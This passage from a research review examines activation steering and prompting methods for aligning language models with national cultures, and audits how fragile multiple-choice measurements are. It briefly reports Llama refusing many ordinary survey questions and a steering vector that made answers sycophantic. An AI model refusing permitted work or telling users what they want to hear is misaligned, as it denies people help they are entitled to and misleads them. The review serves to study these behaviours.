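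Language was also a particularly crude stand-in for culture in the DFKI experiment. Spain, Mexico and Ecuador shared one Spanish vector. Where FLORES had no exact match, the team used a substitute, sometimes an odd one. They used the vector for Kabyle (a Berber language) for Algerian Arabic, Sinhala for Sri Lankan Tamil, and Malay for Singaporean Mandarin. Al Ghussin and colleagues acknowledge that their method conflates language with culture.

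The settings also differed. Veselovsky and colleagues tuned the layer and strength for each country, while the DFKI entry used one setting for all of them. The strengths are not comparable, because a vector scaled to a length of 1 may make only a very small change in a large model. Increasing the strength did not solve this, since strengths of 3 and 5 often damaged Qwen2.5-72B's answers when applied in early layers.

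Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment*, come closest to separating these explanations. They removed the country names from BLEnD, so that Gemma 12B had to infer the country from the language, as in the pumpkin question. Steering the model towards English, a common way to improve its general knowledge in other languages, made its answers to these local questions worse. Steering for local knowledge worked best in deeper layers than steering for general knowledge. Steering towards each at its own depth improved both kinds of answer, but it did not recover all of the local knowledge lost to earlier alignment with English. Steering can therefore help on BLEnD too, at least when the prompt leaves the country out.

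## Steering hidden states along two value axes

Steering can also move a model along a value dimension instead of towards one country. If one vector reliably made a model more secular and another made it more self-expressive, a developer could combine them to reach any position on the Inglehart–Welzel map. Dang and colleagues tested this idea on small open models (Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-3-4B and Gemma-3-4B), with Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam as targets.

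### Turning survey questions into dilemmas

Asking the survey questions directly worked badly. Llama refused to answer 10 percent of them when the prompt named a country and 30 percent when it described the country in detail. Qwen answered everything, but 40 percent of its answers were a 5 or 6 out of 10 and did not change with the country.

Dang and colleagues therefore rewrote the map's ten questions as dilemmas with two options. For example, a question about the importance of religion became a dilemma in which the respondent's company is considering replacing religious holidays with elective ones. Option A, the secular answer, supports the change, and option B opposes it. Gemini 2.5 Flash drafted the dilemmas, and the researchers selected 600, divided equally among work, family and the law. They used half to build and tune the vectors and the other half to test them.

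A model's answer is the probability it gives to the secular or self-expressive option. The researchers average this probability over the dilemmas for each question and convert it to the original survey scale, so an average of 0.7 on a ten-point question becomes 1 + 0.7 × 9 = 7.3. The ten results determine the model's position on the map. This method treats confidence as strength of conviction, so a model that is almost certain about a mild preference scores near the extreme of the scale.

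The human positions still come from the original survey, so the distances mean little unless people's choices in the dilemmas reflect the values they report there. To check this, the researchers gave 65 Vietnamese respondents the ten survey questions and 30 dilemmas, three for each question. They tested whether a person's answer to a survey question predicted their choice in each related dilemma, and whether it correlated with the number of matching choices out of three.

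| Survey question | Axis | Correlation | Passed a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of God | Traditional–secular | 0.65 | Yes |
| Respect for authority | Traditional–secular | 0.58 | Yes |
| Children's independence | Traditional–secular | 0.41 | Yes |
| Abortion | Traditional–secular | 0.07 | Yes, the first test only |
| National pride | Traditional–secular | 0.12 | No |
| Homosexuality | Survival–self-expression | 0.57 | Yes |
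| Trust in people | Survival–self-expression | −0.30 | Yes |
| Happiness | Survival–self-expression | 0.20 | No |
| Signing petitions | Survival–self-expression | 0.13 | No |
| National goals | Survival–self-expression | −0.11 | No |

Six of the ten questions passed at least one test. On the traditional–secular axis, only the question on national pride failed. On the other axis, only the question on homosexuality clearly passed, because the correlation for trust was negative. Unless the researchers reversed the coding for the trust question, people who said that most others can be trusted chose the trusting option less often.

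Dang and colleagues attribute some of the failures to differences between the dilemmas and the survey. For example, the happiness dilemmas set happiness against duty, while the survey asks people how happy they are. The researchers suggest that such dilemmas capture the broader axis instead of the specific question. This check provides no evidence for that suggestion, though it may be true.

### Choosing the vector, the layers and the strength

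The researchers run the model twice on each training dilemma, once with each option appended to the situation. The steering vector is the average difference between the resulting hidden states, a difference of means like the country vectors that Veselovsky and colleagues used. The holiday dilemma, for example, contributes the difference between the hidden states for supporting and opposing the new policy.

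The researchers then tried the vector at each layer with a strength of 0.2 and kept the four layers where it changed the answers most consistently. These were layers 16 to 19 of 36 in Qwen, 12 to 15 of 34 in Gemma, and 8, 9, 11 and 12 of 28 in Llama.

To set the strength for combined steering, they built a preliminary vector from 180 of the 300 training dilemmas and tested strengths from 0 to 0.6 on the other 120. They kept the strength that brought the model closest to the target country's survey position, then rebuilt the vector from all 300. Above 0.6, the model's position barely moved and its text became less fluent.

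The method requires no training, but this tuning still needs a target. When the researchers added the vector to a prompt, the strength they chose ranged from 0.06 for Gemma steered toward Denmark to 0.54 for Llama steered toward India.

The combined method also uses the target in its prompt, which contains a national profile built from the country's average answers to the same ten questions. This comes close to giving the model the answers that the researchers will score. The profiles also seem to contain a mistake. They describe the Danish persona as "Not very happy" and the Mexican one as "Not at all happy", although both countries usually do well in international happiness surveys. A reversed answer scale would explain this. The vector may therefore be at least partly correcting for a faulty prompt.

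### Prompt, vector or both

The researchers tested two combinations. One adds the ordinary vector to a model that has the profile in its prompt. The other uses a vector built with the profile already in place. These are the distances from the human position for the three countries furthest from the models' defaults:

| Model | Country | Default | Country named | Profile | Profile and ordinary vector | Profile and profile-based vector |
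|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | India | 3.66 | 3.59 | 2.55 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Gemma | Mexico | 3.90 | 3.71 | 3.02 | 1.60 | 1.93 |
| Gemma | Vietnam | 3.05 | 2.95 | 1.18 | 1.67 | 0.96 |
| Llama | India | 2.45 | 2.58 | 2.20 | 1.86 | 1.96 |
| Llama | Mexico | 2.65 | 2.80 | 2.76 | 2.05 | 2.04 |
| Llama | Vietnam | 1.80 | 1.88 | 1.53 | 1.14 | 1.11 |
| Qwen | India | 3.59 | 3.48 | 2.40 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
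| Qwen | Mexico | 3.81 | 3.68 | 3.48 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Qwen | Vietnam | 2.97 | 2.78 | 2.87 | 0.30 | 0.21 |

Naming the country hardly helped and moved Llama slightly further from all three countries. The effect was much weaker than Tao and colleagues or Eren and colleagues found with survey questions on larger models. The profile worked better overall, but it was almost useless for Qwen and Vietnam.

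Combining the profile with the ordinary vector cut Qwen's average distance from these countries by 85 percent from its default, compared with 62 percent for Gemma and 27 percent for Llama. Llama ended up furthest away on average even though it had started closest. For Llama and Qwen, the profile-based vector gave similar results to the ordinary one, so building a new vector for each country's prompt seems hard to justify.

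For Gemma, the profile alone worked better than the profile with the ordinary vector on both Vietnam and Denmark (for Denmark, the distances were 1.19 and 1.63). The researchers could have left the vector out by choosing a strength of zero, so the best strength on the tuning dilemmas was evidently not the best on new ones.

Dang and colleagues found that combined steering significantly reduced the distance in 22 of 24 tests. Each test compares combined steering with the model's default, so the tests do not show how often the vector improves on a good prompt. They also report that combined steering beat the vector alone on average, but their table of distances omits the vector-only results.

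### When one axis moves the other

A vector for one axis should ideally leave the other alone. Dang and colleagues measure how far it falls short of this with the entanglement ratio,

E = |movement on the other axis| / |movement on the intended axis|.

A score of 0 means that the model moved only along the intended axis, and a score of 1 means that it moved equally far along both. *Cultural Value Alignment Via Latent Activation Steering in Large Language Models* (Dang and Masud, 2026), an earlier version of the study, reports an extreme case. On legal dilemmas, a survival–self-expression vector with a strength of 0.2 moved Gemma by −1.0 on that axis and −2.3 on the traditional–secular axis. The ratio is 2.3, so the vector had more than twice as much effect on the unintended axis.

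The averages are lower but still high:

| Model | Method | All dilemmas | Family | Legal | Workplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Vector | .77 | .56 | .77 | .88 |
| Gemma | Vector and profile | .73 | .59 | .67 | .89 |
| Llama | Vector | .72 | .55 | .52 | .81 |
| Llama | Vector and profile | .53 | .47 | .36 | .83 |
| Qwen | Vector | .81 | .83 | .79 | .73 |
| Qwen | Vector and profile | .74 | .72 | .71 | .80 |

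Adding the profile reduced entanglement in all three models, most of all in Llama, but it did not help on workplace dilemmas, such as whether an employee should contradict a manager. Respect for authority belongs to the traditional–secular axis and acceptance of homosexuality to the other. Where the axes remain entangled, a developer who steered a model towards deference to suit a Vietnamese office might also make its advice less accepting of gay colleagues.

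Gemma's failure with Denmark shows a different problem. In all three kinds of dilemma, combined steering moved the model towards the Danish position on the traditional–secular axis but away from it on the self-expression axis. Gemma apparently started out more secular than the Danes but less inclined to self-expression, so it needed to move down on the first axis and up on the second, but the vector lowered its score on both. India, Mexico and Vietnam are easier targets because the models start out too high on both axes, so lowering both scores helps.

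### Does the coupling come from human values?

The two axes correlate at 0.474 across countries in the World Values Survey. Dang and Masud argued that the models had learned this relationship, and called the high entanglement a "critical validation" of how well the models reflect human data. They dropped that phrase in the later version but still suggested that the entanglement reflects a real link between the axes in human societies.

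The idea is plausible, since models learn from text in which secular and self-expressive views often appear together. But the coupling looks too strong to match the human pattern. If countries are spread about equally on both axes, a correlation of 0.474 means that a country one unit higher on one axis is on average about 0.47 units higher on the other. A model that reproduced this pattern would therefore have a ratio of about 0.47, but the vectors alone give 0.72 to 0.81. The ratio also ignores direction, so a model that became more secular and less self-expressive could get the same score as one that followed the human pattern.

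Alternatively, the vectors may be imprecise. Someone who supports elective holidays may be less religious or may just want more personal choice, which is closer to self-expression. A vector built from such dilemmas would mix the two values even if the model stored them separately.

Qwen's results are the best evidence that the steering is imprecise. The same survival–self-expression vector moved the model by +0.15 on workplace dilemmas and −0.22 on legal ones, so one of these movements must have been in the wrong direction. The net movement over all dilemmas was only −0.0013. Dividing by such a small number would make the entanglement ratio enormous for almost any movement on the other axis, which is another reason to treat the ratio with caution.

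One way to separate the explanations would be to remove from the first vector, *v*, whatever it shares with the second, *w*:

new *v* = *v* − ((*v* · *w*) / (*w* · *w*)) × *w*.

If the new vector no longer moved the model along the second axis, the overlap between the vectors would explain the coupling. If it still did, the model's later layers would have to be linking the two values. Until someone runs such a test, imprecise vectors seem the likelier explanation for at least part of the coupling, and the match with human data is suggestive at best.

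### The effect on general knowledge

To see whether steering damaged the models in other ways, Dang and colleagues gave them 1,000 questions from Global-MMLU, a multilingual exam on school and university subjects. These are the shares of correct answers, averaged over the four target countries:

| Method | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | .585 | .734 | .608 |
| Country named | .587 | .718 | .593 |
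| Profile | .598 | .719 | .562 |
| Vector | .561 | .707 | .564 |
| Profile and ordinary vector | .575 | .700 | .536 |
| Profile and profile-based vector | .567 | .704 | .530 |

In the worst setting, Gemma lost 7.8 percentage points and Qwen lost 3.4. Llama dropped only slightly, and part of that drop could be chance. Qwen moved furthest on the map on average but lost less than half as much as Gemma, so the models that moved further did not always lose more.

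The profile alone lowered Gemma's score by 4.6 points, compared with 4.4 for the vector. Asking a model to answer as Aarav from India, with his views on God and petitions, apparently interferes with its answers to questions unrelated to India. A developer could limit the damage by using the profile and vector only for requests about values or manners.

Some of the exam questions are culturally sensitive, and the averages do not separate these from the rest. Lower scores on questions that assume Western knowledge would be less worrying than lower scores in arithmetic.

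### Building vectors from recognisable features

One response to imprecise vectors is to build them from smaller parts. Khanuja and colleagues did this for their writing experiments, using the features that sparse autoencoders find in hidden states. They started with 4,334 statements about 22 countries and recorded each feature's highest activation in each statement. Then they calculated how much the feature reveals about the country:

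I = Σ P(a, c) × log(P(a, c) / (P(a) × P(c))),

where *a* is the feature's activation, *c* is the country, and the sum runs over all combinations. This quantity, called mutual information, is zero if the feature is equally active whatever the country, and high if the feature responds mainly to a few of them.

The researchers kept the most informative features and averaged their activations for each country. To steer towards Thailand, for example, they subtracted the average of the other 21 countries from the Thai average, converted the difference back into hidden-state vectors and added these across the model's layers.

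The main advantage is that developers can inspect the vector's contents. Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey shared a feature for olives and olive oil, and a tea feature was active for 18 countries. India had a feature for its cuisine and institutions, and Russia had one for sanctions and geopolitics. A developer who wanted help with Russian etiquette could presumably leave out the sanctions feature.

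On Gemma-2-9B, adding the vector to a prompt that named the country won 55 percent of comparisons for cultural faithfulness and 59 percent for less common cultural details. Results for the vector alone varied a lot by country. Compared with prompts that named the country, it won 19 of 25 faithfulness comparisons for Thailand and lost three, but won five and lost 11 for Egypt. When the prompt also named Egypt, the steered texts won 13 and lost five. Khanuja and colleagues suggest that the model needs the name to identify the culture before the vector can add detail, though they do not know why this applies only to some countries.

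For each country, the researchers chose the smallest of four steering strengths at which steered texts scored higher for cultural content than texts from a prompt that named the country. The vector's later wins over that prompt therefore partly result from this selection. Its wins for less common details are more convincing because the researchers did not select for them directly.

Khanuja and colleagues also report that steering spreads the model's cultural defaults more evenly across countries. Without a country in the prompt, 60 percent of Gemma's texts most resembled the United States or the United Kingdom. On an index where 0 means that all 22 countries appear equally often, the score fell from 0.333 to 0.115 when the prompt named a country and to 0.051 with steering alone. But they measured resemblance with the same features that the steering amplifies, so a large improvement was almost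 guaranteed.

Finer features do not fully separate neighbouring cultures either. Steering towards Japan also made texts resemble those about South Korea and China. In *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, Yamamoto et al. (2026) suppressed neurons they had linked to culture, which lowered scores on cultural benchmarks by up to 30 percent but left general language tests largely unaffected. They also found that neurons specific to one culture supported knowledge of related cultures. Some overlap between neighbours may therefore be part of how models store cultural knowledge, in which case no choice of vector would remove it.

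### Learning the vector from examples

*YaPO* goes a step further and trains the vector on preferred and rejected answers. It also works with the features of a sparse autoencoder. If *h* is the hidden state, enc converts it into features and dec converts features back, the steered state is

new *h* = dec(max(0, enc(*h*) + *λ* × *v*)) + *h* − dec(enc(*h*)),

where *v* is the learned vector and *λ* its strength. The maximum stops a feature from becoming negative, so a feature with an activation of 0.5 falls to 0, not −1.5, when the vector subtracts 2. The last two terms restore whatever the autoencoder loses in the conversion.

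Each training example has a question, a culturally suitable answer and a less suitable one. Training adjusts *v* so that adding it makes the suitable answer more likely relative to the other, and subtracting it does the opposite. The language model and the autoencoder stay frozen.

This method is a borderline case of "training-free" alignment. It leaves the model's weights unchanged, but each culture needs its own training run and its own examples, which are harder to collect than the training is to run. A run took 10 minutes on eight GPUs for Gemma-2-2B and 30 minutes for Gemma-2-9B.

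The researchers used 15 countries and regions in five languages, with several that share a language, such as Brazil, Mozambique and Portugal. They compared YaPO with three other kinds of vector on Gemma-2-2B. These are averages over the 15 cultures:

| Vector | Multiple choice, no country | Multiple choice, country named | Open answers, no country (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2% | 30.3% | 4.67 |
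| Simple average of hidden states | 32.7% | 41.4% | 2.61 |
| Average of sparse features | 30.7% | 39.3% | 4.74 |
| Learned, without sparse features | 27.5% | 33.3% | 4.91 |
| Learned, with sparse features (YaPO) | 36.0% | 43.3% | 4.88 |

YaPO scored highest on multiple-choice questions. Even without a country in the prompt, it scored higher than the unsteered model did with one, which Veselovsky and colleagues' averaged vectors never did. But YaPO was trained on examples from the same dataset, and its gains were very uneven. When the prompt named no country, accuracy rose from 37.0 to 68.2 percent for Nepal but only from 12.6 to 14.0 percent for Morocco.

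The sparse features made no real difference to open answers once the researchers trained the vector, and YaPO lowered the English average from 6.27 to 6.00. The simple-average vector, which did worst on open answers, was also sensitive to steering strength. Its multiple-choice accuracy often collapsed at strengths above 0.5, while YaPO still worked at 1.5 or 2.

The reference answers came from Gemini, and the researchers filtered and curated them. The scores therefore show how well a vector can steer a small model toward Gemini's portrayal of Morocco or Nepal, which is not quite the same as cultural alignment measured against local people's answers.

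YaPO did little harm to general knowledge. On MMLU, the English exam on which Global-MMLU is based, Gemma-2-2B scored 57.58 percent without steering and at least 56.9 percent with any of YaPO's vectors. This loss was much smaller than Gemma-3-4B's in Dang and colleagues' test, perhaps because YaPO changes only one layer and was tested without a persona prompt.

YaPO's advantage on multiple-choice questions largely disappeared on the larger Gemma-2-9B, tested in Arabic. Across prompts that named the country and prompts that didn't, accuracy was 24.1 percent without steering, 25.6 percent with YaPO and 26.5 percent with the learned vector that used no sparse features. The researchers did not tune the strength of either learned vector for this model, so YaPO might do better with tuning. But on this evidence, it is hard to recommend adding sparse features for anything larger than a very small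 model.

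## Whether measured gains survive a change of question format

Nearly all the gains so far were measured on multiple-choice questions. If a method moves a model from option A to option B, the model may have become more aligned with, say, Vietnamese culture, or it may only be responding differently to the list of options. Two audits help distinguish these explanations, one by changing the layout of survey questions and the other by reassigning the answer letters after the researchers have built a steering vector.

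### Reversing the options

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested three assumptions behind most survey-based studies of cultural alignment:

- **Stability:** a model's cultural leaning stays the same when only the presentation of a question changes.
- **Extrapolability:** a match with a culture on a few issues predicts a match on others.
- **Steerability:** a prompt can reliably make a model answer like people from a given culture.

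The study tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. To check whether responses were stable, it used 180 GlobalOpinionQA questions with four ordered answers and made two format changes that should not affect the model's choice. One reversed the options, so that "very important" came last instead of first, and the other asked for the option's text instead of its number.

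The study judged the size of the shifts by comparing them with real differences between countries. With answers rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between the 15 countries was 0.114. A model would shift by about this much if it moved one step on a four-point scale (0.33) in the same direction on about a third of the questions. The models often shifted by more than this, so reversing a list could move a model further than a typical difference between countries.

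Sensitivity to question format is mainly a problem for claims about a model's cultural position, such as GPT-4o's distance of 0.20 from Finland. Tao and colleagues averaged over ten descriptions of the respondent, but this doesn't correct for the order of the options. Comparisons of the same model with and without an alignment method are more reliable, because a fixed preference for the first option affects both measurements. They can still be misleading if the method changes how strongly the layout affects the model's answers.

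### Choosing between cover letters

Another of the stability tests did not ask about values at all. GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters in two opposite tones, for example individualist and collectivist, to produce 100 pairs for each of Hofstede's six dimensions. The models then judged the letters, and Khan and colleagues varied four things: whether the models compared two letters or rated each separately, how many points the scale had, which role they played (hiring manager, applicant or career coach), and whether they had to give reasons first. These are the effect sizes, with an asterisk for those significant at the 1 percent level:

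| Dimension | Compare or rate separately | Number of points | Role | Reasons first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | 0.043 | 0.069* | 0.293* | 0.178 |
| Indulgence | 0.168* | 0.088* | 0.064 | 0.487* |
| Long-term orientation | 0.053 | 0.067* | 0.367* | 0.770* |
| Masculinity | 0.076* | 0.031 | 0.088 | 0.283* |
| Power distance | 0.025 | 0.046* | 0.106 | 0.015 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | 0.102* | 0.043 | 0.338* | 0.298 |

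More than half of the effects were significant, and asking for reasons had the largest effect. Preferences changed least on power distance, the dimension most relevant to contradicting a manager.

However, the effect sizes are hard to compare. When comparing two conditions, the published formula multiplies each average by that condition's share of the samples before subtracting. Two identical averages would therefore appear to differ if one condition had more samples. That may be why an effect of 0.298 was not significant while one of 0.283 was.

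*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) objects that the audit treats instability as one phenomenon. This is fair because some of these changes are not trivial. A career coach might reasonably prefer a different letter than a hiring manager would, and people also judge differently when they have to justify themselves. Answers that change when the options are reversed are better evidence of a fault, since nobody's view of democracy should depend on which end of the scale comes first.

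### From one dimension to another

To test extrapolation, Khan and colleagues had the models answer Hofstede's questionnaire as people from 65 countries. They clustered the countries using all six dimensions, then checked how closely clusters based on fewer dimensions matched. With only a few dimensions, agreement was close to chance. It rose above 0.8 (1 is perfect) as dimensions were added, but this is partly automatic, because five dimensions contain most of the information in the full six.

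Human country scores showed much the same pattern, so this is mainly a problem with narrow tests and would remain even if the models were perfect. The uneven results across topics in Wedgwood and colleagues' study also suggest this.

### How far prompted models stayed from people

The steerability test asked whether a model with a country prompt resembles that country's people more than other countries' people do. Khan and colleagues calculated

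ratio = average distance between models and people / average distance between people in different countries.

A ratio below 1 would mean that the models were closer to people than people in different countries were to each other. The ratio was 6.14 with AlKhamissi and colleagues' anthropological prompt and 1.94 with a prompt that the DSPy software had optimised using real survey answers as examples. Even the best single model for each prompt had a ratio above 1 (5.66 and 1.38, respectively).

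Part of the 1.94 ratio probably comes from comparing a model's single answers with country averages. If two countries average 0.45 and 0.55 on a question, they are 0.10 apart, but the closest option a model can choose for the first country is 0.33, which is 0.12 away. Even a perfectly informed model would have a ratio above 1 on that question.

The ratio of 6.14 probably arose because the models misread the scale or answered in the wrong format. If countries typically differ by about 0.114 on a question, this ratio means the models' answers were about 0.70 away from people's, while random answers would be only about 0.4 away. The optimised prompt contained worked examples, which would have corrected either mistake. The lower figure is therefore the better guide to how well these models could represent a country, though it is still poor.

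### When the model has to choose

The audit's most striking result concerns an earlier claim by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values lives differently depending on nationality. Their study had models choose between outcomes, such as saving a number of people in one country or in another. From these choices, they concluded that GPT-4o ranked Pakistani lives above Chinese ones and both above American ones.

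Khan and colleagues compared all pairs of the same 11 countries in both orders, using two versions of the answer scale. On the four-point version, which had no neutral option, GPT-4o again favoured some countries over others. The five-point version added "No preference", which GPT-4o chose every time, so all 11 countries tied at 0.50.

The forced-choice objection is that a question without a neutral option can make a model's indifference look like a value. *Mind the Gap* (2026) supports this objection with tests in which 24 models could answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". When asked directly for their preferences, the models chose one of these answers between 48.2 and 100 percent of the time.

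*Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of film preferences, argues that developers train models to hedge and that forced comparisons reveal the leanings this hides. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) provides some supporting evidence from tests of social bias. Adding a "Prefer not to answer" option rarely changed the measured bias by more than five percentage points, and when models did not abstain, their preferences were close to those in the forced version. A model's abstention rate was also a poor indicator of how biased it was.

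That reply does not settle the GPT-4o case, because the model always gave a neutral answer when it could, leaving no unforced choices to compare. However, each pair appeared in both orders, so a preference for the first option should have cancelled out. The ranking may therefore reflect a weak but real association that matters only when the model has to choose.

Whether a forced-choice test is appropriate depends on how the model will be used. If the model must shortlist one of two candidates, even a weak leaning can decide the result, so it matters. A model that gives workplace advice can tell an employee in Hanoi that the answer depends on their manager, and a test that forbids this reply measures a leaning the employee would never see.

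Of the earlier results, those on crash dilemmas are the most likely to change with the question format. DISCA swaps the options to cancel a preference for one letter, but the model still has to let one group die. Much of DISCA's improvement came from making the model less confident, as one would expect if the original preferences were weak and the format exaggerated them. Dang and colleagues' steering results also depend on two-option dilemmas. NormAd's results are less likely to depend on the format, since it allows "neither" and takes its correct answers from written norms.

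### Are newer models steadier?

The five models in Khan and colleagues' audit are now old. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) tested twenty newer ones, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 224 two-option scenarios based on the Inglehart–Welzel axes. It varied the topic and the model's role, such as adviser or judge of someone else's behaviour. For 11 models it also varied the language and the temperature.

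The models kept roughly the same rank order throughout, but their scores shifted by more than 20 percent of the scale. A stable order is enough to determine which of two models is more secular, but cultural alignment depends on the distance between a model's score and a country's, and a shift of that size could turn a good match into a bad one. The models also differed in how sensitive they were to the assigned role, by a factor of 5.3 on one axis and 6.5 on the other.

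Even the stable ranking is less certain than it appears, because the options were always shown in the same order. In 129 of the 141 scenarios that a word-based check could classify, the option that raised the score came second. A model that tended to choose the second option would therefore score high in every condition and keep its rank. Didenko and colleagues report that a pilot found no substantial order effect, but they no longer have its sample size or results. They plan to repeat part of the test with the options swapped.

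Ordinary questionnaires may have a worse problem, which is that models tend to agree with both a statement and its opposite. Didenko and colleagues cite a study by Meyer and colleagues that gave 29 psychological questionnaires to 56 models. Such questionnaires often contain opposite statements, such as "I like parties" and "I avoid parties". Agreement with one kind was negatively correlated with agreement with the other in people (−0.69 to −0.82) but positively correlated in the models (+0.61 to +0.81). Such response habits accounted for 81 to 90 percent of the variation in the models' answers, compared with 9 to 16 percent in people's.

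Scenarios seem to reduce some of this instability. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), rewording the prompt produced an average coefficient of variation of 9.3 percent in value questionnaire scores, but only 2.5 percent in scores from scenario decisions. However, steadier answers may not agree with those from other formats. *STONIC* (2026) gave open-weight models the same value tests in several formats. For a Gemma 4 model, two of the formats agreed at 0.79, but a third agreed with each of them at only about 0.11. Didenko and colleagues point out that the median correlation in *STONIC* between a model's questionnaire answers and its free-text responses to situations was 0.04. Wedgwood and colleagues found that GPT-5.4's results changed with the framing of the request, which also suggests that newer models still have this problem.

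### Reassigning the answer letters

In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested a more specific doubt about steering vectors using NormBank, a collection of social norms that Caleb Ziems and colleagues published in 2023. Each entry describes a behaviour, its setting and circumstances, and labels the behaviour as taboo, normal or expected. For example, cooking food on a boat is expected of the chef but taboo for the engineer.

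Such pairs are useful for building a vector because only the circumstances and the label differ. Gao and colleagues asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to classify the behaviours, using A for taboo, B for normal and C for expected. To steer from taboo to expected, they used the difference between the two labels' average hidden states at the last token before the answer. At that point the model has processed the options and is about to output a letter, so the vector may represent the judgement that a behaviour is expected, a tendency to answer C, or both.

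They then froze the vector and reassigned the letters so that A meant "expected", B "taboo" and C "normal". The vector should now raise the score of A relative to B if it had captured the meaning, but should still raise C relative to A if it had captured the letters, even though C now means "normal".

The vector's effect clearly followed the letters rather than the meaning. Averaged over the models and all three pairs of labels, the score gap between the old letters grew by 3.00, while the gap for the correct meaning changed by −0.33. The vector thus multiplied the odds of the old target letter over its rival by about 20 and lowered the odds of the correct answer over its rival by about 28 percent.

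The other assignments showed the same tendency:

| Meaning of A, B and C | Change for the old letters | Change for the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

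A test that used only the original letters would have shown a gain of 4.63 but not where it came from.

Gao and colleagues shuffled the rows and replaced the letters with X, Y and Z or 1, 2 and 3 to check whether the vectors instead encoded a position on the page. The vectors followed the order of the labels more than the row, so a vector built to favour C also tended to favour Z and 3, though less strongly. Qwen's vectors were an exception in these tests and followed the meaning more than the letters.

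### A small part of the vector

Gao and colleagues also split each vector in two. One part lay in the directions that most affect the scores of the answer letters relative to each other, and the rest was at right angles to it. For perpendicular parts, the squared lengths add up:

|vector|² = |letter part|² + |rest|².

The letter part made up 15.4 percent of the vector's squared length but kept 96.3 percent of its effect on the old letters, while the rest of the vector kept 1.0 percent. Some concentration was inevitable, because the researchers chose the letter part's directions for their influence on letters. But random vectors of the same length, built from the same directions, had only a small fraction of the effect, so the vector must have been pointing towards particular letters.

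Removing the letter part did not leave a strong vector for norms either, since the remainder had little effect on meaning. Building the vector from the end of the scenario, before the question and options appeared, did not help much. It removed 98.3 percent of the letter effect but also shrank the already small effect on meaning.

Still, the same vectors moved the models' answers in the right direction when the models had to answer with the words "taboo", "normal" and "expected" instead of letters, so the vectors contained some meaning. But they did not make the models better at telling taboo cases from expected ones. A vector like this may just make every behaviour seem more expected, and an adviser with that bias would approve of the engineer's cooking as readily as the chef's.

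### Where meaning won

Social Chemistry 101, a collection of everyday actions that people have judged bad, ok or good, gave the opposite result. Averaged over the four models, the vectors moved answers towards the correct meaning under all five reassignments, always by more than their effect on the old letters. Steering can therefore change a judgment about behaviour, not just the choice of letter.

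The choice of layer may explain the difference better than the dataset does. Gao and colleagues steered most of the models near the middle layers for Social Chemistry 101, but about three quarters of the way through for their main NormBank test. When they repeated the NormBank test at the halfway point, meaning again had a slight advantage over letters. Letters had the advantage in later layers, closer to where the model produces its answer.

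Their partial remedy is to build a vector under each of the six letter assignments and average them, so that the effects of the letters mostly cancel out. This reduced letter-following in every model, and in Llama and Gemma meaning became the dominant influence. The gain with the original letters fell from 4.62 to 1.26, while the gain with written labels rose from 2.85 to 3.91, so a developer who used only the original test would have rejected the better vector.

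### Which steering results are exposed?

Dang and colleagues' steering is less likely to depend on option letters, because they built their vectors from the text of each option alone and applied them at or before roughly the middle of each model. The letters could still affect their tests, where they inferred the model's leaning from the scores of two listed options.

Veselovsky and colleagues recorded activations at the last token of multiple-choice prompts, where Gao and colleagues found that a model can follow answer letters more than meaning. But Gemma 2 9B, which both teams used, did this only in its later layers, and most of the layers Veselovsky and colleagues found useful came earlier. Their vectors also changed free text. When asked for a traditional dance, a model suggested a Levantine dabke, which a preference for a particular answer option cannot explain. Khanuja and colleagues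 and the DFKI team built their vectors from ordinary statements and sentences, so those vectors could not have encoded answer letters.

In the YaPO tests, the simple-average vector raised multiple-choice accuracy but made open answers much worse. Of the results, this looks closest to what Gao and colleagues warned about. Letter-following may be the cause, though the vector may also have damaged the model's writing.

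A method can also change a model's written answers without reliably changing its multiple-choice answers. Gao and colleagues applied published vectors for refusal and for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) to two Llama 2 models. The refusal vector made the models much more likely to choose the refusing option but did not make them refuse more often in writing. The sycophancy vector had no reliable effect on multiple-choice answers, but it made written answers more sycophantic by 1.1 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Both gains and failures on multiple-choice questions are therefore weak evidence about the advice a model will write.

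### Do open answers fit better?

An obvious response is to remove the answer options. *Break the Checkbox* (Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou, 2025) put the ten Inglehart–Welzel questions to GPT-4o, GPT-4, Llama 3.3, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek-R1 in four formats. Every prompt first asked the model to imagine being a married, well-educated man from the country in question. Two formats listed the options, in the original or reversed order. The other two presented a statement such as "Abortion is always justifiable" and asked for an opinion, adding either "Take a clear stance" or "Feel free to express yourself". GPT-4o converted the free answers to survey scores, and its scores matched the researchers' reading in about 96 percent of a sample of 200.

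Kabir and colleagues conclude that models fit a culture better when they can answer freely. Their English results for Germany, Bangladesh and the United States give only partial support. These are averages over the five models and three countries:

| Format | Soft accuracy | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|
| Listed options | 66.8% | 43.3% |
| Listed options, reversed | 66.3% | 35.3% |
| Open, clear stance | 68.9% | 37.3% |
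| Open, free expression | 70.3% | 40.0% |

Open answers did better on soft accuracy but worse on exact matches. Hedging could explain this, since soft accuracy favours neutral answers. The results with German prompts support the paper's conclusion better, since free expression beat the listed options on both measures. The Bengali results are unusable because, for every model, the figures for the last three formats repeat the English figures for the first three, which looks like a copying error.

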